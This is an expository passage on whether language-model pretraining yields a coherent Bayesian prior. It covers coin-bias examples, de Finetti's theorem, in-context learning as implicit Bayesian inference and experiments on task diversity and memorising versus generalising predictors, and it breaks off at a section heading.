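# Whether pretraining gives a language model a coherent Bayesian prior

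## What would it mean for a language model to have a prior?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Most models in public use are then trained further to follow instructions or to reason, and are called post-trained models. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution a reasoner holds before seeing some evidence, and Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it afterwards. Many researchers now describe language models in these terms, saying that pretraining leaves the model with a prior and the prompt updates it.

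Whether a language model has a prior depends on what the prior is a distribution over. On one reading, every language model has one, even a model with random weights, but on other readings the claim could be false.

### Next-token prediction and in-context learning

A language model writes text by repeatedly adding a token. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a prompt asking who directed *Fight Club*. The network returns a probability distribution over tokens, and the software samples a token from it, which might be "David". The software then appends "David" to the prompt and runs the network again, and this time it might sample "Fincher".

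Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that these probabilities fit real text. The fit is measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 on the right token gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two. Each training step shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

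A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its output still adapts to the prompt. If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will very likely continue in French. This is called in-context learning, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts with learning that changes a model's weights. The term traditionally covers prompts with a few worked examples, but researchers also use it more broadly, for instance when a model works in a language that appeared only in its prompt. Because the weights don't change, the examples can affect the output only by changing the conditional probabilities of the text that follows them. A Bayesian also learns by conditioning on evidence, which is the starting point for comparing the two.

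### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed probability θ, its bias, which the forecaster does not know. The bias is the latent task in this example, meaning the unobserved source of the observations. Four terms describe how a Bayesian forecaster proceeds.

The prior is a distribution over the coin's bias θ before any toss. A uniform prior gives equal weight to all values between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses given θ, which is θ for one head and θ² for two. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to total one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the tosses. The posterior predictive is the forecast for the next toss, and its probability of heads is the average of θ weighted by the posterior.

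Before any toss, the average of θ under the uniform prior is 1/2, so heads has probability 1/2. One head changes the density from flat to 2θ, because a head is more likely when θ is high. The new average is ∫ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3. A second head gives the density 3θ² and a forecast of 3/4. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the forecast is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

A different prior gives different forecasts from the same tosses. The last column below uses a prior that puts half its weight on a bias of 0.2 and half on 0.8.

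| Heads seen (no tails) | Forecast of heads, uniform prior | Forecast of heads, two-point prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.800 |

The two columns start at the same value and then diverge, because the two-point forecaster's forecast can never go above 0.8, however many heads come up. Both sets of forecasts follow the rules of probability, and they differ only because the priors differ.

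### Every language model is coherent over strings

A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the rules of probability, whether or not it is accurate. For a language model there is one sense in which coherence comes free. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

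The probabilities of all sequences of length n sum to one. For any given beginning, the probabilities of the last token sum to one, so summing over that token leaves the sum over sequences of length n − 1, and the same step can be repeated down to the first token. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the general result that any rule that provides a forecast for the next observation after every possible history defines exactly one probability law for the whole sequence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about words, where the joint law and the next-word distributions determine each other.

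Real texts end, so the model also needs an end-of-text token, and a badly built model might never produce it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a two-letter model that can never stop once it has written the letter b. Its finite strings have a total probability of only 1/3, and the other 2/3 goes to infinite strings. The paper also proves that no transformer of fixed depth, the architecture behind most current language models, can lose probability to infinite strings in this way. A transformer's internal values stay within bounds however long the text grows, so the probability of stopping never approaches zero. Even the two-letter model is coherent, because it defines a valid probability distribution over finite and infinite strings together.

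A model can be coherent without learning. Take a model of coin tosses that gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, 1/10 after a head and 7/10 after a tail. The four two-toss sequences then have probabilities 0.05 (two heads), 0.45 (head, tail), 0.35 (tail, head) and 0.15 (two tails), which add up to one. Bayes' rule also applies to them: if the second toss was heads, the probability that the first was heads is 0.05/0.40, or 1/8. But the model makes heads less likely after a head, so it does not learn a coin's bias. A model that always gives heads probability 1/2 is also coherent, and it learns nothing from the tosses.

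One can call a language model's distribution over strings its prior, and its reading of a prompt Bayesian updating. Both labels are correct by definition, because the probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prompt. They also apply to a randomly initialised network, so the claim that pretraining gives a model a Bayesian prior must mean something stronger.

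### Three stronger claims

The claim that a language model has a prior can also mean at least three stronger things. The model might have a prior over latent tasks, a prior over propositions about the world, or a prior that matches the pretraining data. Any one of these could be true of a model without the others.

**Latent tasks.** Here the idea is that the model responds to examples as if it had started with a distribution over the rules that might have produced them. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes out the ideal. After k examples, each a question x with an answer y, the probability of a task f is proportional to

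P(f) · f(y₁ | x₁) · … · f(yₖ | xₖ)

that is, to its prior probability times the probability it gives to each answer. The forecast for a new question is the average of the tasks' own forecasts under those weights. The claim is that some choice of P(f) makes this average equal, or nearly equal, to what the model outputs. It does not require a list of tasks somewhere in the network. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the model does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior. What matters is the behaviour.

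A product is the same in any order, so the ideal forecast depends on which examples the prompt contains, not on how they are arranged. If shuffling the examples changes a model's forecast, that counts against the claim, at least for tasks where order carries no information. Fan treats such changes as deviations of the practical algorithm from the ideal and keeps the assumption. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it fails as a defence of the claim about actual models because it would excuse a deviation of any size.

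Coin flips offer an even simpler refutation. Under any prior over biases, another head can't lower the forecast of heads, because it shifts weight towards higher biases. The model that went from 1/2 to 1/10 after a head therefore has no implied prior over biases, since no such prior would generate its forecasts. By contrast, a model that still gives heads a probability of 0.6 after a thousand heads does have an implied prior, though a bad one, because its forecasts are compatible with putting all the weight on a bias of 0.6.

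**Propositions.** In ordinary speech, a prior is a degree of confidence that something is true, such as that it will rain or that a drug works. Philosophers call this a credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that next-token probabilities attach to tokens and measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, so they are not credences. To derive a credence from them, the paper proposes asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the total probability of assenting replies by the total probability of assenting and dissenting replies. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" 0.02, with the rest spread over evasive or irrelevant replies, the credence is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97.

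Keeling and Street describe two other common measures. One is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and the other is to ask it the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. They also warn that such techniques may fail to track a model's credences even if it has any.

Whatever the measure, it would count against a coherent prior over propositions if a model's probabilities for a proposition and its negation did not add up to one, or if its probabilities broke the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses that law to test frontier models, which are post-trained, so the results bear only indirectly on pretraining. The test uses separate calls to obtain the probabilities of an event X, of each state of some hidden factor, and of X given each state. It then compares the direct answer for X with the one computed from the other probabilities.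 Suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance of rain, and a 0.8 chance of a delayed train if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. These answers imply that the chance of a delay is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If the model's direct answer is 0.5, the two differ by 0.8 on the log-odds scale that the test uses, where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

The chain rule does not guarantee consistent answers to questions with related meanings, because the questions are different strings and nothing in a distribution over strings ties the reply to one to the reply to another. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model need not even be coherent about propositions, since it is trained to match text that contradicts itself. If people in the training corpus answered "yes" to some question 70% of the time and to its negation 60% of the time, because people like to agree, a base model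 that predicted the corpus perfectly would reproduce both figures. Its credences in the proposition and its negation would then add up to 1.3. On their view, post-training that rewards truthful answers could make the norm of coherence apply. If they are right, propositional incoherence in a base model may show only that the model has learnt its corpus well.

The remaining claim is that the model's conditional probabilities match those of its training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) adopts an approximate version of this claim as a working hypothesis and notes that checking it directly across a whole corpus is infeasible. Most long prompts never occur in the corpus, so their continuations can't be counted. Short sequences can be, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the probabilities that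 base models give to words with estimates from counts of one- to five-word sequences in each model's own training corpus. A large, systematic mismatch with these estimates would be evidence against the claim. A close match would be less conclusive, because a good model uses far more than five words of context and should depart from the estimates wherever the wider context matters.

The check becomes exact when the experimenters write the data source themselves. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences alone, with no post-training. They compared the transformers with a reference Bayesian model, an explicit calculation that uses the prior from which they drew the training sources. On new sequences from the same prior, the transformer's extra log loss over the reference equals the average KL divergence between their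 forecasts, which is zero only if the forecasts agree. They trained one two-layer model on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, which are the two priors in the table above. On test coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The two reference calculations differ by 2.290 bits, so each network had learned its own training prior almost exactly.

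The result was different for a harder source, in which each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values from two independent processes, and the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models were losing 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source's parameters. By the same measure, the reference Bayesian model was losing 0.038, and a cruder Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairing was losing 0.124. The two-layer models therefore did roughly as well as a Bayesian with the wrong prior, and clearly worse than one with the prior of their training data. Eight-layer models with more training were losing 0.040.

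### Exchangeability

A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) lets us restate the claim about latent tasks entirely in terms of predictions. Without that restatement, the claim looks the hardest of the three to check, because nobody observes latent tasks.

The theorem concerns exchangeable sequences, which are sequences whose probability stays the same when their items are reordered. The forecasts for the coin with a uniform prior have this property. For example, each order of two heads and one tail has probability 1/12, although the individual forecasts differ. Head-head-tail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, while head-tail-head and tail-head-head each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2.

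The words in a text are not exchangeable. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, observe that some aspects of text are nearly exchangeable because order matters little to them, such as the topic of a document or the items in a list of fruit. For in-context learning, the relevant units are larger. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, expect whole question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable, but not the tokens inside them.

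Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that a forecasting rule must satisfy for its sequences to be exchangeable. First, the forecast must not depend on the order of past observations. Second, at every point the next two observations must be as likely in one order as in the other. A forecaster that gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, 0.9 after one head and 0.5 after one tail violates the second condition, because head-then-tail has probability 0.05 and tail-then-head has probability 0.25. The first condition does not rule this out, since a single past toss has only one possible order. An experiment that only shuffles the examples in a prompt and compares the final answers tests the first condition but not the second.

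### De Finetti's theorem, and reading a prior off predictions

De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails behaves as if someone had drawn a bias θ from a prior and then tossed a coin of that bias independently, again and again. In symbols, there is a distribution π over θ such that any particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability

∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ π(dθ)

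and π is unique. The theorem extends well beyond coins, with an unknown distribution over outcomes taking the place of θ. The words "as if" are essential. Fortini and Petrone illustrate them with an urn of white and coloured balls whose composition is fixed but unknown. No one drew the composition from a prior. A forecaster who thinks the order of the draws uninformative will nevertheless issue the same probabilities as if someone had. In the same way, a model with exchangeable predictions has an implied prior even if no part of its network stores one.

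We can find that prior by multiplying forecasts. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ under the prior, and it is also the product of the first n forecasts along a run of heads. For a coin with a uniform prior, the forecasts 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 have running products 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are the averages of θ, θ² and θ³. The first two forecasts give the prior's mean, 1/2, and its variance, 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12. The averages of all powers of θ determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so the full list of forecasts along a run of heads determines the prior.

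Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied how to test a self-declared expert who issues a forecast every day. They proved that if two exchangeable forecasters agree at every step along a single infinite sequence, whether or not it is a run of heads, they have the same prior and so agree on every other sequence too. A tester could therefore in principle recover an exchangeable expert's prior without asking what the expert would have forecast had events gone differently.

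The other way to recover the prior is to simulate a long run of tosses, drawing each one from the model's current forecast and appending it to the sequence before drawing the next. The proportion of heads converges to a value that is one random draw from the prior, and many repetitions approximate the whole distribution. Fortini and Petrone describe this procedure for forecasting rules in general, and Ye and Namkoong apply it to transformers, which generate text in the same way. If the prompt already contains some tosses, the procedure gives draws from the posterior instead. The martingale property, which is weaker than exchangeability, is enough for this method because it makes the forecasts and the simulated frequencies converge to the same limit.

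The theorem is about infinite sequences, but in practice both routes stop at a finite length, so a short list of forecasts does not determine the prior. The uniform prior produces the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, but so does a prior with half its weight on a bias of about 0.211 and half on about 0.789. Their forecasts differ only after a third head, when the uniform prior gives 4/5 and the other gives 7/9.

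The other consequence is that a model which is exchangeable only up to some fixed length may have no implied prior. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) gives the simplest kind of example, a set of distinct items put in random order. With one head and one tail, the sequences head-tail and tail-head each have probability 1/2, so the law is exchangeable. But two heads never occur. Under any prior over biases, that would require θ to be 0 with certainty, and then heads could never occur at all. The general pattern is drawing without replacement, where an item becomes less likely to appear again each time it is drawn. A prompt whose author avoids repeating examples is somewhat similar, and a model that had learnt to predict such prompts well would depart from de Finetti's form for a good reason.

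## Why might next-token training produce a Bayesian predictor?

The pretraining objective rewards a network only for giving a high probability to the next token, and it includes neither a prior nor Bayes' rule. But if the training sequences come from a mixture of latent tasks, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are exactly the ones a Bayesian would make. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a prior in a trained model.

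### Log loss and the posterior predictive

Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a latent task θ from a prior π and then producing the tokens one by one from that task. The network receives only the tokens, not θ.

Take the coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Among all training sequences that begin with a head, two thirds have a head in second place, because coins with a high bias produce more of those sequences. If the network gives heads probability q at this point, its average loss there is

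−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 2/3. The loss is then about 0.918 bits, compared with 1 bit for q = 1/2 and 1.21 bits for q = 0.9. So the best forecast is the Bayesian one, and a network can find it without representing a bias at all, just by matching how often heads follows heads.

The general argument has two parts. Let P be the probability law of the training sequences, and let Q be the law that the network defines through its next-token probabilities. The expected log loss over a whole sequence is

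E[−log Q(x₁…xₙ)] = E[−log P(x₁…xₙ)] + KL(P ‖ Q)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P, so the loss is lowest when the network's forecasts equal the conditional probabilities of P. The second part uses the way the sequences arose. Because P is a mixture over tasks, its conditional probabilities are

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = ∫ P_θ(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) π(dθ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

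This is the posterior predictive, the average of the tasks' forecasts weighted by each task's probability given the tokens so far. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) calls a transformer trained on such data "Bayes-filtered" because each token it learns to predict is in effect a sample from the posterior predictive.

Some of the experiments below use squared error instead of log loss. The best forecast is then the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, so the network learns to predict that mean rather than the full distribution.

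### What the result assumes

The argument involves tasks only in its second part. The first part holds for any source of sequences, and its only conclusion is that the network reproduces the conditional probabilities of its data. Whether those probabilities amount to inference over an interesting set of latent tasks depends on how the data were generated.

The result also assumes enough data for the average training loss to approximate the expected loss, a network large enough to represent the posterior predictive, and an optimiser that finds the minimum. Real training falls short on all three to some degree.

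Training also puts hardly any pressure on forecasts after rare histories, because the expected loss weights each history by how often the source produces it. For example, a source that tosses coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 produces exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses about once in 60 billion sequences. A network could give absurd forecasts after such a sequence and barely increase its expected loss. This matters for prompts because a few-shot prompt, with its list of unconnected examples, is also an unusual piece of text.

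### Documents with a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for language. It models each document as having a latent concept. For instance, a short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a language model that has inferred that a document is a biography can predict what sort of word comes next. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from one position to the next and emits a token at each position. The corpus is a mixture of these hidden Markov models.

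A prompt might state, on separate lines, that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begin a line about Marie Curie that should continue with "Polish". In a biography, an occupation would follow the word "German", but here another person's name follows it. The prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the correct one. Xie and colleagues asked whether exact Bayesian inference over concepts would still find the correct one.

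Their argument compares the correct concept θ* with each wrong concept θ. Every example in the prompt changes the odds between the two. Inside an example the tokens really do come from θ*, so on average they favour it, by an amount equal to a sum of KL divergences over the example's k tokens. At the boundary between examples the unnatural jump may favour θ, but only by a bounded amount. The correct concept wins if, for every wrong θ,

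Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where the two terms on the right bound the damage done by the way examples start and by the delimiters between them. Suppose that the tokens of each example contribute 3 units of evidence, in natural logarithms, and the boundary costs at most 1. Then the log-odds against the wrong concept grow by at least 2 per example on average, and five examples typically shift the odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With ever more examples the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible answer.

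Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they contain more tokens from the right concept. The inputs themselves are therefore evidence, as well as their pairing with outputs. If concepts vary continuously, some wrong ones are always too close to θ* to rule out, but they give nearly the same predictions as θ*. Under extra conditions, the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

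The theorem is narrower than later discussion of it might suggest. It concerns only which answer the predictor ranks as most probable, so it could hold even if the predictor's probabilities were quite inaccurate. It requires the prompt's concept to be one of those that generated the pretraining data. It also assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so it describes a certain kind of text source. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained on that source behaves the same way.

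Xie and colleagues ran that experiment on GINC, a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents drawn from a mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of network) on it from scratch, with no post-training. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples did not help when the pretraining data had only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, so variety alone was not enough. It failed again on prompts from five new concepts absent from pretraining, as one would expect from a Bayesian predictor whose prior gives those concepts no weight.

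Other results from GINC show that models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples per prompt, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81.2% of prompts correctly, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered 95.8% correctly. With a gap that large, at least one of them was not close to the ideal predictor on these prompts. This is probably because the prompts are rare under the pretraining distribution, so two networks can predict documents equally well and still differ on prompts. Accuracy also varied by 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples. This does not show that the network departs from Bayes' rule, because the tokens of a GINC document are not exchangeable and the exact predictor may itself depend on order.

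### How large is the gap to the Bayesian predictor?

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, replaced the assumption of a perfect fit with a bound on the misfit. In their setting each training prompt comes from a new task. The source picks a family of functions (say, linear ones), then a function f from that family, and then p examples of f with noise. The network predicts the next value, and its expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

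error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the network's prediction and the Bayesian prediction. The posterior variance is the error the Bayesian predictor would still make, because a few examples do not fully determine f. Of these two parts of the error, only the Bayes gap depends on the network.

For a simplified transformer, trained on N prompts of length p, they proved that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

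m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the dimension of an example, and α measures how smooth the Bayesian prediction is as a function of the prompt. The first term is the price of limited capacity and the other two are the price of limited data. More features lower the first term and raise the second. The 1/N term does not shrink with p, so longer prompts can't fully make up for having few of them. This makes sense, since each prompt contains only one draw from the prior over functions, however long it is.

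The part of the posterior variance that comes from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided the families differ enough in their predictions. After that, the error is no larger than the worst-case error of the best method for the true family. Wakayama and Suzuki also found that when a prompt's inputs have a different distribution from those in training, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

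They checked the trend by training networks with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. A formula using both pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas using only N or only p accounted for 3% and 2%, respectively.

The bound establishes less about ordinary transformers than the title suggests. The simplified network takes a plain average over the examples, so their order cannot affect its output, and the prompts in the theory are exchangeable. The bound also applies to the parameters with the lowest training loss, which training does not necessarily find. In the task-diversity experiments below, trained transformers end up well away from that minimum.

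### Tests where the prior is known

Experimenters who write the data source themselves can test a network against a known prior, as Feder and Urbanke did with their coin models.

Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, set a harder task, in which the prior changes from sequence to sequence. Each sequence contained 20 small datasets generated with a shared prior, followed by a target dataset. To predict the target well, the network had to estimate the prior from the first 20 datasets and apply it. For linear regression, the prior over the coefficients was a normal distribution centred on a value μ, which varied between −8 and 8 in training. The predictions of a small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch with no post-training, came very close to the exact posterior predictive across this range. The model did about as well as a standard Bayesian computation that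 used the same data and the correct form of the statistical model.

When μ was outside the training range and the target dataset had few points, the network did better than that Bayesian computation. The computation used the training distribution of μ as its prior, so it gave no weight to values beyond 8. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates to new priors. If so, it did better there because it departed from Bayesian inference under its training distribution.

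All of these comparisons are between forecasts, and different priors can sometimes give the same forecasts, so a match does not always show which prior a network has. Aswadi and colleagues therefore tried to recover the prior itself using predictive Monte Carlo, the simulation method that Fortini and Petrone describe. The model generates many long sequences, and the latent task estimated from each one is approximately a draw from the model's implied prior, or from its posterior if the sequences begin with a prompt.

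For a transformer trained on tosses of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, the method gave a nearly flat distribution of biases when the prompt was empty. When the prompt contained 32 tosses with 5 heads, it gave a distribution close to the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18. The method uses only the model's ordinary output.

Aswadi and colleagues then applied it to three richer sources. The first was an urn with balls of 12 types in unknown proportions, and the second was linear regression with eight unknown coefficients. The third was a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, with 10 symbols and an unknown table of transition probabilities. To estimate the latent task from a finished sequence, they used the frequencies of the ball types, a least-squares fit, and the observed frequencies of transitions. For regression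 the model generated only the outputs, and the experimenters drew the inputs at random. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch, each on a fixed list of tasks drawn from a broad distribution. With short lists the results were these:

| Source | Tasks in training | Implied prior | Posterior after a prompt from a training task | Posterior after a prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
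| Urn | 8 | Matches the list of training tasks | Matches the exact posterior over the list | Matches the exact posterior over the list |
| Linear regression | 8 | Matches the list | Matches the exact posterior over the list | Matches neither the list nor the broad distribution |
| Markov chain | 4 | Matches the list | Matches the exact posterior over the list, less clearly | Matches the exact posterior over the list, less clearly |

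Most of the results in the table support the Bayesian account. The networks had the prior they were trained on, and they updated it correctly even on some prompts that no training task had produced.

The odd result came from regression prompts on new tasks, where the samples fitted neither the exact posterior over the eight training tasks nor the exact posterior under the broad distribution. Aswadi and colleagues give two explanations and could not decide between them. The network may have some third posterior on such prompts, or the method may have failed, because it needs the model's forecasts to settle to a limit as the sequence grows. The exact posterior predictive has that property, but a trained approximation to it might not, and attempts to check the weaker conditions on TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, have so far been inconclusive. Agreement between the samples and a known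 answer is evidence that the method worked, but this check is unavailable when the answer is unknown.

### The task-diversity threshold

In those experiments the prior was simply the list of training tasks. That stops being true when the list is long.

An experimenter could take M coins from a mint whose coins have uniformly distributed biases, and train a network only on tosses of those M coins. One Bayesian predictor for these tosses has a prior that gives weight 1/M to each of the M coins, and another has the mint's uniform prior over biases. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call these the memorising and the generalising predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). For any finite M, the memorising predictor has the lowest loss on the training source, so by the log-loss argument the network ought to become that predictor.

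Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with linear regression in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples in a sequence. Each task was a vector w of eight coefficients, and the M training vectors came from a normal distribution. The memorising predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the M training vectors, with weights proportional to

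exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Its estimate is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the inputs and outputs seen so far, and it is the posterior mean under the normal prior.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely tracked the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and began to solve new tasks that the memorising predictor could not. Raventós and colleagues then trained it for longer without adding tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer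 closer to ridge regression, although this left the training loss above the achievable minimum.

Lack of exposure to the tasks does not look like the cause. The standard run had 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks the network saw each one about 3,900 times. A smaller model kept the same threshold when trained four times as long, up to 2 million steps. The network was also not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues built a memorising predictor that replaced each task vector with a small cloud of the best possible width, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

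"Non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The same network is close to an ideal Bayesian whose prior is the normal distribution, which is arguably the more sensible prior. A statistician who had seen 32,768 vectors scattered like draws from a normal distribution would expect the next one to be new, unless told that the list was complete. The broader prior is a mistake only as measured by the training loss, which is lower for a predictor that treats the list as complete.

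Models trained on GINC failed on unseen concepts, but they were trained on only five. The regression models also failed on new tasks when they were trained on few tasks. The two sources are too different to compare directly, but the GINC result is only weak evidence that models trained on many more concepts would fail in the same way.

### Transient generalisation

The prior can also change during a single training run. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers from scratch on the same kind of regression problem and tracked their predictions throughout. With very few tasks, a network went straight to the memorising predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and got better at new tasks, then moved towards the memorising predictor and got worse at them.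 With 182 or 256 tasks, it ended up between the two, and with 362 or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there.

Why would a network pass through a solution that it later abandons? Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights, which is a different thing from inference over tasks. After n samples, that theory scores a solution by approximately

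n × (average loss) + λ × log n

where lower is better and λ measures the solution's complexity, as a kind of effective number of parameters. Ridge regression is simple but slightly inaccurate on the training source. Memorising is more accurate but needs room for the list. Because n grows faster than log n, simplicity counts for more early on and accuracy counts for more later.

Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 per sample but adds 100 to λ. It then takes over after about 117,000 samples. A longer list makes the two predictors more alike, and if this cuts the difference in loss to 0.001, memorising takes over only after about 1.4 million samples. A longer list should also raise λ, which delays the switch further.

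The measurements partly support this. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around where the detour first appeared. It then levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. Those networks may have only partly memorised the list. The larger difficulty is that the formula eventually favours memorising any finite list, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. The cause might be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference over weights. A preliminary analysis did not determine which of these was responsible.

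Wurgaft and colleagues found both effects outside regression too, in urn and classification problems, and Aswadi and colleagues found them in the posteriors they recovered by predictive Monte Carlo. For urn problems with short prompts, the recovered posteriors showed the shift from one prior to the other, but a comparison of forecasts did not.

### Which prior do the training data induce?

Researchers often speak of the prior "induced by the pretraining data". In the log-loss argument this phrase is unambiguous, because the data come from a mixture of tasks and the prior is the distribution of tasks in that mixture. The argument does not distinguish the tasks that actually occur in the data from the wider distribution they are sampled from, but the experiments on task diversity do. Trained networks behave as if their prior covered only the tasks in the data when there are few of them, and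 as if it were the wider distribution when there are many.

The data alone do not determine which of the two priors a network acts on. The standard network of Raventós and colleagues had its threshold above 16,384 tasks, and a smaller one between 2,048 and 4,096. With a list of 8,192 tasks, more training therefore pushes the larger network towards memorising the list and the smaller one towards ridge regression. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold. In the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the same network on the same data acted on one prior early in training and on another later. The prior is better described as a result of the training run, because it depends on the size of the network, the regularisation and the length of training as well as on the data.

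A network may not have a prior at every stage of training. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict their transformers' outputs almost perfectly, throughout training, as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising forecasts. They derive the weights from the loss and complexity of the two predictors, with three fitted parameters. The weights depend on how much training the network has had and on how many tasks, and they don't change as the prompt gets longer. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would instead shift the weights towards whichever prior had predicted the prompt better.

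The two coin priors from the previous section show the difference. After 50 heads in a row, the forecaster with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 gives heads a probability of 0.80, and the forecaster with the uniform prior gives 0.98. A fixed half-and-half average gives 0.89. A Bayesian who started with equal credence in the two priors would be almost certain of the uniform one and would give 0.98. The fixed average also violates exchangeability, though only slightly in short sequences, giving head-head-tail a probability of 0.08169 and head-tail-head 0.08167. So no prior over biases reproduces its forecasts exactly. If the weighted-average model is right, a network partway between the two predictors has no implied prior in the strict sense, even though both predictors have one.

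A regression network above the threshold has a prior over latent tasks, even though its probabilities do not match its pretraining data. A mismatch between a language model's forecasts and the statistics of its corpus would therefore not show that the model lacks such a prior.

### What does not carry over to natural text

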